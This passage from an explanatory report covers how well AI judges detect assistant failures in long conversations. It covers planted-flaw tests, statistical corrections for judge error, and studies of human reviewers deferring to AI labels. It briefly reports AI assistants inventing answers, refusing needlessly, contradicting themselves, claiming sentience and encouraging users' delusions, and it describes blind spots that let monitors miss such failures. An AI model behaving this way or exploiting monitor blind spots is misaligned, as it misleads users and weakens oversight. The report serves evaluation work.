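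Training raised Con-J-Qwen2-7B's accuracy from 1% to 74% at 128,000 tokens without lowering it on a standard test with short texts. The gain was smaller at the lengths most relevant to conversations. Accuracy did not change at 4,000 tokens, and at 16,000, close to the length of a 50-exchange conversation, it rose from 27% to 55%, which is slightly better than guessing. Before the training, the judge rarely gave a usable answer.

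Training a judge only on short texts doesn't always make its accuracy collapse on long ones. Selene-Mini, which was also trained as a judge without long texts, scored between 51% and 59% at every length. Its underlying model could already handle long inputs, but Selene-Mini was close to guessing even at 4,000 tokens, so it had little accuracy to lose.

A judge's weakness can also affect the assistant it helps train. In another experiment, a model wrote two answers to each of 4,000 prompts with long texts, a judge picked the better one, and the researchers trained the model on the judge's picks. With the retrained judge, the model improved on a separate set of long-text tasks. Picks from an ordinary judge trained on short texts were not effective for training the model.

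These experiments used documents, and none tested whether a judge reading a conversation overlooks the same instructions the assistant did. A developer could check this by testing the judge on failures that people have found in several assistants' conversations. If the judge finds a smaller share of its own model family's failures than of other models', it probably has the same weakness that caused them, and a judge from another company would be safer.

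### One flaw in one turn

The tests above check whether a judge prefers the right text, which it can do for the wrong reason. *RankJudge* is stricter. It gives the judge two conversations about the same research paper, medical abstract or company report, one of which contains a planted flaw. The judge must pick the better conversation, locate the flaw in the other and name the type of flaw, and it gets credit only if all three answers are right.

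A judge that guessed at random would earn credit about once in 140 tries, because it must choose between two conversations, ten exchanges in each, and seven types of flaw. If it only had to name the better conversation, it would be right half the time.

Two of the seven flaws are cross-turn failures. In one, the assistant contradicts an earlier statement without saying so, for example by changing "the primary factor" to "one of several factors". In the other, it follows an instruction for several turns and then breaks it in an otherwise competent answer, much as the assistant does with the hospital project. The other five flaws are evading the question, hiding the answer in confused writing, inventing an answer, refusing needlessly and failing to ask what an ambiguous question means.

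The researchers had GPT-5.5 write the good and flawed conversations separately, because if the flawed one had been a copy of the good one with an error inserted, the judge could have found the error by looking for the difference. Both conversations included the same temptation to make the error. If the flaw was an invented answer, for example, the user in each conversation asked something the document didn't cover, and the assistant in the good one admitted it didn't know.

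Planting flaws is difficult. Of 1,200 pairs, automatic checks rejected 379, often because the flaw hadn't appeared as planned or because another reply contained an unsupported claim. The researchers then hand-labelled a random 120 of the remaining pairs and found problems in 17. They also dropped the hardest 5% of pairs, where bad labels were most common. Some of those pairs may have been difficult but correctly labelled, so the final test is somewhat easier than it might be.

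*RankJudge* rates 21 judges and the pairs they judge on one scale with the Bradley–Terry model, treating each attempt as a match between a judge and a pair. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning the match. The judges' ratings ranged widely, from 762 points to 1,959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 1,510.

The type of flaw mattered as much as the judge. The median pair's rating was 849 when the flaw was a needless refusal and 1,525 when it was a failure to ask for clarification. These ratings imply that Opus 4.7 would earn credit on about 98% of typical refusal pairs but only 48% of typical clarification pairs. A judge's average score therefore depends heavily on the mix of flaws in the test.

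Pairs with contradictions distinguished well between judges. After the automatic checks, there were 96 such pairs, and on 94 of them some judges earned credit and others didn't. The judges split this way on 104 of the 156 pairs with invented answers. Weaker judges tended to label almost any flaw as evasion, so they may have detected that something was wrong without identifying what.

GPT-5.5 came second, but it had also written the conversations. When Opus 4.7 wrote a smaller set instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh place and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. A developer should therefore also test a judge on flaws that a different model planted.

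In a smaller experiment, each judge scored the conversations one at a time from 1 to 10. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversations more than 4 points higher than the others. The gap was less than 1 point for the three weakest judges. This setup is closer to monitoring an assistant in practice, where the judge has no better conversation to compare with.

### Have newer judges improved?

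The loss of accuracy on long inputs has shrunk the most. On *MemoryRewardBench*, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell by 30 percentage points as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, while the newer Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 2. Newer models also often beat larger, older ones on the benchmark as a whole.

Progress on order effects is less clear. GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on fewer pairs of creative writing than the older GPT-4o-mini, but on more pairs of medical reviews (56% compared with 49%). Letting a model reason before it answers does not always help. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B contradicted itself more often in both collections, and its average accuracy fell from 58% to 53%.

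A newer version of a model can be a worse judge. Opus 4.7 did worse in *RankJudge* than the older Opus 4.6, and four rewritten prompts did not close the gap. The researchers suspect that Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much it reasons, often reasoned too little. It used about 550 tokens per verdict, compared with about 1,720 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The comparisons of reply length include too few judges, all from 2025 or earlier, to show a trend. None of the judges in this section is newer than mid-2026, so a developer choosing one in December 2026 will probably have better models available. The results are more useful for deciding what to test than for ranking judges.

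### A planted-flaw test for long conversations

*RankJudge* breaks its results down by subject and type of flaw, but not by conversation length. Every pair in the main test contains a flaw, so the test doesn't measure how often the judge reports flaws in pairs that have none. A developer can extend the method to cover both.

The developer starts with 50 conversations of 50 exchanges each that people have read in full and found sound. Each conversation takes 52 minutes to read, so one reader needs about 43 hours for the whole set. The developer then makes shorter versions of 25 and 10 exchanges by removing exchanges that nothing else depends on. Finally, the developer plants one flaw in each copy, varying the type of flaw, the length of the conversation and the distance between the turns that the judge has to compare.

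Suppose the user gives an instruction in exchange 2. The assistant can break it in exchange 7, 22 or 42, a gap of 5, 20 or 40 exchanges. The shortest conversations have room only for the smallest gap, so there are six combinations of length and gap. The developer can use the same six combinations for contradictions. A gradual change of role has no single faulty turn, so the developer can vary only the length and accept any exchange within the change as a correct answer.

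The set also needs flaws that are obvious from one reply, such as dangerous medical advice, with some early in the conversation and some late. If the judge finds these at every length but misses replies that break earlier instructions, it has trouble comparing turns. If it misses both kinds of flaw as conversations grow, the amount of text is the more likely cause.

This makes 21 combinations, or 1,050 flawed transcripts, plus 150 sound ones. The judge gets one transcript at a time, in a new session, and isn't told whether it contains a flaw. Editing a copy is acceptable here because the judge is never shown the original. But someone has to check that later messages still make sense after the edit, since a user who noticed a broken promise would probably complain about it.

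The judge has to say whether anything is wrong and, if so, in which exchange. It gets credit only for naming the right one. The developer then reports recall for each combination and the share of sound conversations that the judge wrongly flags at each length. These invented results for broken instructions show why one overall figure is not enough:

| Length | Recall, gap of 5 | Recall, gap of 20 | Recall, gap of 40 | False alarms in sound conversations |
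|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 exchanges | 90% | – | – | 4% |
| 25 exchanges | 88% | 70% | – | 8% |
| 50 exchanges | 86% | 68% | 50% | 20% |

Here, recall barely changes with the length of the conversation but falls sharply as the gap between the instruction and the reply widens. Shortening the input would improve recall only if it brought the two closer together, for instance by repeating the user's standing instructions before each reply. False alarms, however, rise with length. If 5% of real 50-exchange conversations contained a broken instruction and the judge found two thirds of them, about 85% of its alarms would be false.

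With 50 transcripts per combination, a recall of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. The difference between 88% and 86% in the table could therefore easily be chance, but the fall from 86% to 50% is too large to be. Using the same 50 conversations for every combination also makes comparisons more precise, because an unusually difficult conversation affects them all.

The same transcripts can serve to test for the other errors, as long as the developer changes one thing at a time.

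| Suspected error | What to change | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate on long inputs | Add unrelated exchanges without changing the gap | Recall falls or false alarms rise |
| Misses cross-turn failures | Replace a flaw in one reply with a contradiction | Recall falls at the same length |
| Prefers long replies | Pad replies without adding information | Scores rise |
| Depends on position | Swap two candidates, or move the instruction and the reply that breaks it together | The verdict changes |
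| Carries over verdicts | Judge the same transcript after a run of passes or a run of failures | The verdict changes |

A few people should also read some of the flawed transcripts, without knowing where the flaws are. The two people who checked the ordering assistant's conversations missed some defects in conversations of no more than nine exchanges, so an AI judge that finds 70% of the flaws might do as well as a human reader.

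Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, because a model that breaks an instruction on purpose may do it more obviously than one that has lost track of it. The developer should therefore add every real failure that users or reviewers report and calculate recall for those separately. If the judge finds 85% of the planted flaws but only half of the real ones, the planted flaws are too obvious, and the developer can base better ones on the real failures.

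## Combining AI labels with a small human sample

Suppose a developer has 10,000 conversations, each 50 exchanges long. People would need about 8,700 hours to read them all, and the developer can pay for fewer than 200. An AI judge has labelled every conversation and flagged 600 (6%) as failures. The developer wants to know how many conversations really failed, and has to decide which ones people should read.

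### Reading what the judge passed

Checking only the flagged conversations finds failures quickly, but it can't show how many failures the judge missed. In both situations in the table, the judge flags 600 conversations and has a specificity of 99%, meaning that it passes 99% of sound conversations.

| | Judge finds 22% of failures | Judge finds 50% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures in 10,000 conversations | 2,381 | 1,020 |
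| Failures the judge flagged | 524 | 510 |
| Sound conversations the judge flagged | 76 | 90 |
| Failures among the 9,400 it passed | 1,857 | 510 |

Someone who read only flagged conversations could not tell the two situations apart, because they would confirm 87% of the flags in the first and 85% in the second. Reading 100 random conversations that the judge had passed would reveal the difference, with about 20 failures in the first situation and 5 in the second.

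If that reader finds no failures in n random conversations, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n (the rule of three), which is 3% for 100 conversations. If the rate were 3%, a random sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no failures. Among the 9,400 passed conversations, 3% is 282 failures, so a clean sample of 100, which takes 87 hours to read, is weak reassurance about anything dangerous. Lowering the limit to 0.3% would take 1,000 readings without a failure.

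The developer should mix passed and flagged conversations and not tell readers which are which, since someone who expects a fault will look harder for one.

### Correcting the flagged share

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. The judge's flags consist of the real failures it finds and the sound conversations it wrongly flags:

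flagged share = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With 6% flagged, a recall of 0.22 and a specificity of 0.99, the corrected rate is 0.05 / 0.21, or about 24%. If recall is 0.5 and the other figures stay the same, it is 0.05 / 0.49, or about 10%.

The recall of 0.22 comes from the ordering-agent study, where the automatic check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. With nine problems, the 95% interval for recall runs from 6% to 55%, so the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from 9% to 94%. Zhang and colleagues warn that the share of recurring problems caught isn't the same as the share of failing conversations caught, so their figure can only illustrate the method.

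More AI labels don't help much, because the flagged share is already precise, with a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point for 10,000 conversations. Recall is less precise because estimating it takes known failures, which are scarce. If 10% of conversations fail, reading 100 random conversations yields about 10 failures. If the judge caught 5 of them, the interval for recall is 24% to 76%, and the corrected rate lies between about 7% and 22%. With 100 known failures, 50 of them caught, the range for the corrected rate narrows to 9% to 13%.

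Recall measured on planted flaws is a risky substitute for recall on real ones. If a judge finds 85% of planted flaws but only half of real ones, the formula would give a failure rate of 6% when the true rate is 10%.

Specificity matters just as much when the judge flags few conversations. If it were 0.95 instead of 0.99, the 24% estimate would fall to 6%. If it were 0.93, the estimate would be negative, because the judge would be expected to flag more than 6% of conversations even if none had failed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs as similar or not, sets negative estimates to zero. The model's recall of 0.871 and specificity of 0.968 came from 164 human-labelled pairs. The paper notes that the correction assumes both stay constant across the full set.

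The method fails completely when the judge's flags carry no information. A judge that flags 6% of failures and 6% of sound conversations has a recall of 0.06 and a specificity of 0.94, so the formula becomes 0/0. This judge would flag about 6% of conversations whatever the true failure rate was. The formula also becomes 0/0 for a judge that never flags anything.

Judges only slightly better than this are also a problem, because the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of the denominator (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). Reducing the denominator from 0.49 to 0.21 therefore more than doubles the standard error.

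Fiedler mainly warns against comparing two assistants using judge error rates measured on only one of them, which a developer might do to save labelling. Fiedler tried this with two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's recall plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for the other, and reusing the error rates could produce a confident result in favour of the worse model. The developer therefore has to measure the judge's errors separately for each assistant, on conversations of the same lengths, which uses up much of the saving in labelling.

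### Adding the average correction

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating recall. The developer averages the judge's labels over all the conversations, has people label a random sample, and adds the average difference between the two sets of labels in that sample (human minus judge).

Suppose people spend 173 hours reading 200 random conversations and find 20 failures. The judge flagged 10 of these, missed the other 10, and also flagged 2 conversations that the readers thought were sound. If a failure counts as 1 and a sound conversation as 0, the human label minus the judge's label is 1 for the ten misses, −1 for the two false alarms and 0 for the other 188 conversations. The average difference is 8/200, or 4 percentage points. Adding this to the 6% of conversations that the judge flagged gives an estimated failure rate of 10%.

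The readers' own figure is also 10%, because the judge happened to flag 6% of the sample, the same share as overall. The method helps when the sample is unrepresentative. If it had contained too many bad conversations, the judge would probably have flagged more than 6% of it, and the correction would have lowered the estimate.

The standard error combines the uncertainty in the differences with the much smaller uncertainty in the judge's average. The variance of the differences is 12/200 − 0.04², or 0.0584, and the variance of the judge's labels is 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.0564:

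standard error = √(0.0584/200 + 0.0564/10,000) = 0.017

The 95% interval is therefore about 6.6% to 13.4%. The table compares this with two other ways of using the same 200 readings.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 10% | 2.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10% | 1.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with recall and specificity from the same sample | 10% | 2.7 points |

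Without the judge, the developer would need about 300 human readings to get the same precision, so the judge saves roughly 87 hours. The saving is useful but modest because this judge misses half the failures. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give the developer a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples the correction always has greater variance than prediction-powered inference. The correction is mainly useful when the developer has a good estimate of the judge's recall from elsewhere and reason to believe that it still applies.

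A bad judge can make the simple version of prediction-powered inference less precise than human labels alone. If the judge flagged 30% of conversations at random, the standard error would be 3.9 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes the usual remedy, multiplying the judge's labels by a weight. A weight of zero gives the same estimate as human labels alone, so the best weight never gives a less precise one.

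The sample has to be random. If readers avoid the longest transcripts, the correction will reflect the judge's errors on shorter ones. The developer also can't simply send readers wherever failures have already turned up. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most of these methods assume that earlier results don't influence what people label next, although newer versions relax this.

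The correction also treats human labels as the truth, so any failures that readers tend to overlook stay uncounted.

A developer can have people read a larger share of the flagged conversations and weight the results afterwards, but this doesn't necessarily make the estimated failure rate more precise. Suppose an AI judge flags 6% of conversations, and people find 85 failures in 100 flagged conversations and 5 in 100 passed ones. The estimated rate is 0.06 × 85% + 0.94 × 5%, or 9.8%, with a standard error of 2.1 points, which is no better than reading 200 conversations chosen at random. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the passed conversations, so the best split for estimating the rate is about 20 flagged and 180 passed. Finding as many failures as possible, in order to fix them or help the users involved, requires reading mostly flagged conversations. It therefore makes sense to budget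 for the two jobs separately.

### How researchers checked the delusional-spirals labels

Moore and colleagues faced this problem with their 391,562 messages from people who reported psychological harm. They defined 28 codes, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A Gemini model scored each message from 0 to 10 on the codes that applied to its speaker, and a score above a cutoff flagged the message for that code. For each code, the researchers then drew 10 flagged messages and 10 random ones, 560 in total. Three researchers labelled each message without seeing the model's label. Like the model, they saw only the message and the three before it.

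Fleiss' kappa between the three people was 0.613, and Cohen's kappa between the model and their majority was 0.566. This comparison may make the model look closer to human performance than it was, because the majority label of three people varies less than one person's label. Also, half the sample was messages the model had flagged, and the other half was selected at random. On the random half, kappa was 0.56 between people and 0.45 between the model and their majority.

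The choice of sample affected recall even more. Over all 560 messages, the model found 96% of those that people said matched a code. But some of these messages were chosen because the model had flagged them, so the sample contained few of its misses. In the random half, the model found 19 of 25 matches, or 76%. With so few matches, the true figure could be anywhere from about 57% to 89%.

The random half also suggests that the model overcounted. People applied the code being checked to 25 of the 280 messages, and the model applied it to 49. Prediction-powered inference would therefore lower the model's average by about 9 percentage points. That correction pools 28 very different codes, though, and ten random messages per code are too few to correct any one of them. The published estimate that 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking therefore has an error of unknown size.

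For two sensitive codes, two of the researchers read every flagged message. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts, and analyzed only the confirmed messages. This removed false alarms but could not find messages the model had missed, such as those using a euphemism for suicide, so both counts are probably too low. The ten random messages checked for each code contained no misses, but a sample that small is consistent with misses in up to 26% of such messages.

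A three-message window is enough to check whether a message contains an explicit threat, or whether people and the model apply a definition in the same way. It can't reliably show whether the speaker meant what they said. The definitions of suicidal and violent thoughts are supposed to exclude language such as metaphor or role-play, but the user may have set up a story a hundred messages earlier. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing it was a sentient version of a character. From so few messages, nobody could tell when the fiction had stopped. People and the model might then make the same mistake, and this would count as agreement.

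Labelling some messages again with the whole conversation in view would show how often this happens. But the labels would still describe single messages, so they would not measure how often a chatbot contradicted itself or gradually began to encourage a belief.

Moore and colleagues recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before human annotation. If its recall on the random half is typical, the filter would discard about a quarter of the relevant messages before anyone saw them.

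### Dividing the work differently

People can make the decisions while the AI looks for evidence, instead of checking finished labels. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies, which raters judged as accurate or not. An AI rater that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. The AI rater judged each sentence 50 times, and the share of matching verdicts was used as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

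The researchers then showed raters different parts of the AI's work on the difficult sentences. Search results and quotations from sources made raters more accurate when the AI's verdict was right (79.3%, up from 71.3%) and did not reduce their accuracy when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong. When raters saw only quotations, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. Practice may explain some of that gain, because the raters with quotations came from a later round. In a still later round, raters were more accurate on their own, and combining their unaided verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3% accuracy. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

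For a long conversation, the equivalent would be to show the reader exchanges 2 and 29 side by side, word for word, without saying whether the assistant broke a rule. As with shortened transcripts, the reader would miss whatever the AI failed to find. An AI that overlooked an earlier remark may also label the conversation fine with high confidence. Sending people only low-confidence conversations would leave out these cases, so some people still need to read random transcripts in full.

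People can also write the criteria and leave the AI to apply them. This worked well with case-specific questions, where a person had already found the relevant detail, but it is less reliable with general definitions. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), researchers wrote definitions for 38 labels and had Gemini 2.5 Pro apply them to 1,100 items. Two people also labelled 100 of the items, and the average kappa between them was only 0.28. On those items, the model's average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of its labels that were right, was 0.53 out of 1, counting a label as right if either person had chosen it. When people disagree this much about the definitions, a low score for the AI is hard to interpret, so researchers should rewrite the definitions before labelling more data.

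### When readers follow the AI

When people review an AI's labels to save time, they may simply accept them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled excerpts from community discussions by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines. When five people labelled an excerpt without help, a majority chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given it. When other groups saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent this, and the suggestions did not save time.

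Seeing GPT-4's suggestions made people's labels match its own much more closely. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen the suggestions. Agreement between people also rose, since they had all seen the same suggestions. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The labels depend on interpretation, so some people may have changed their minds for good reasons, but a developer could not use their labels as an independent check on GPT-4.

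*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with known answers, in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of company emissions. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, and a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. Reviewers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. Reviewers who had to supply the right figure after rejecting one rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so overall accuracy did not suffer. Still, a form that asks for an explanation only when the reader disagrees with the AI makes agreeing easier. Asking for an explanation either way would remove that incentive.

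Studies differ on whether annotators defer more to suggested labels as they go on. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), annotators questioned an AI's labels at first and then grew comfortable with them. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), two groups accepted around 70% of suggestions throughout and corrected many of the rest.

Readers should label the sample used to correct the judge's average before they see the judge's labels. In the earlier example, they found 10 failures that the judge had missed. If seeing its labels had led them to miss 5 of those failures, the estimated failure rate would have fallen from 10% to 7.5%. The standard error would also have fallen, from 1.7 to 1.3 points, so the estimate would have looked more precise but been less accurate.
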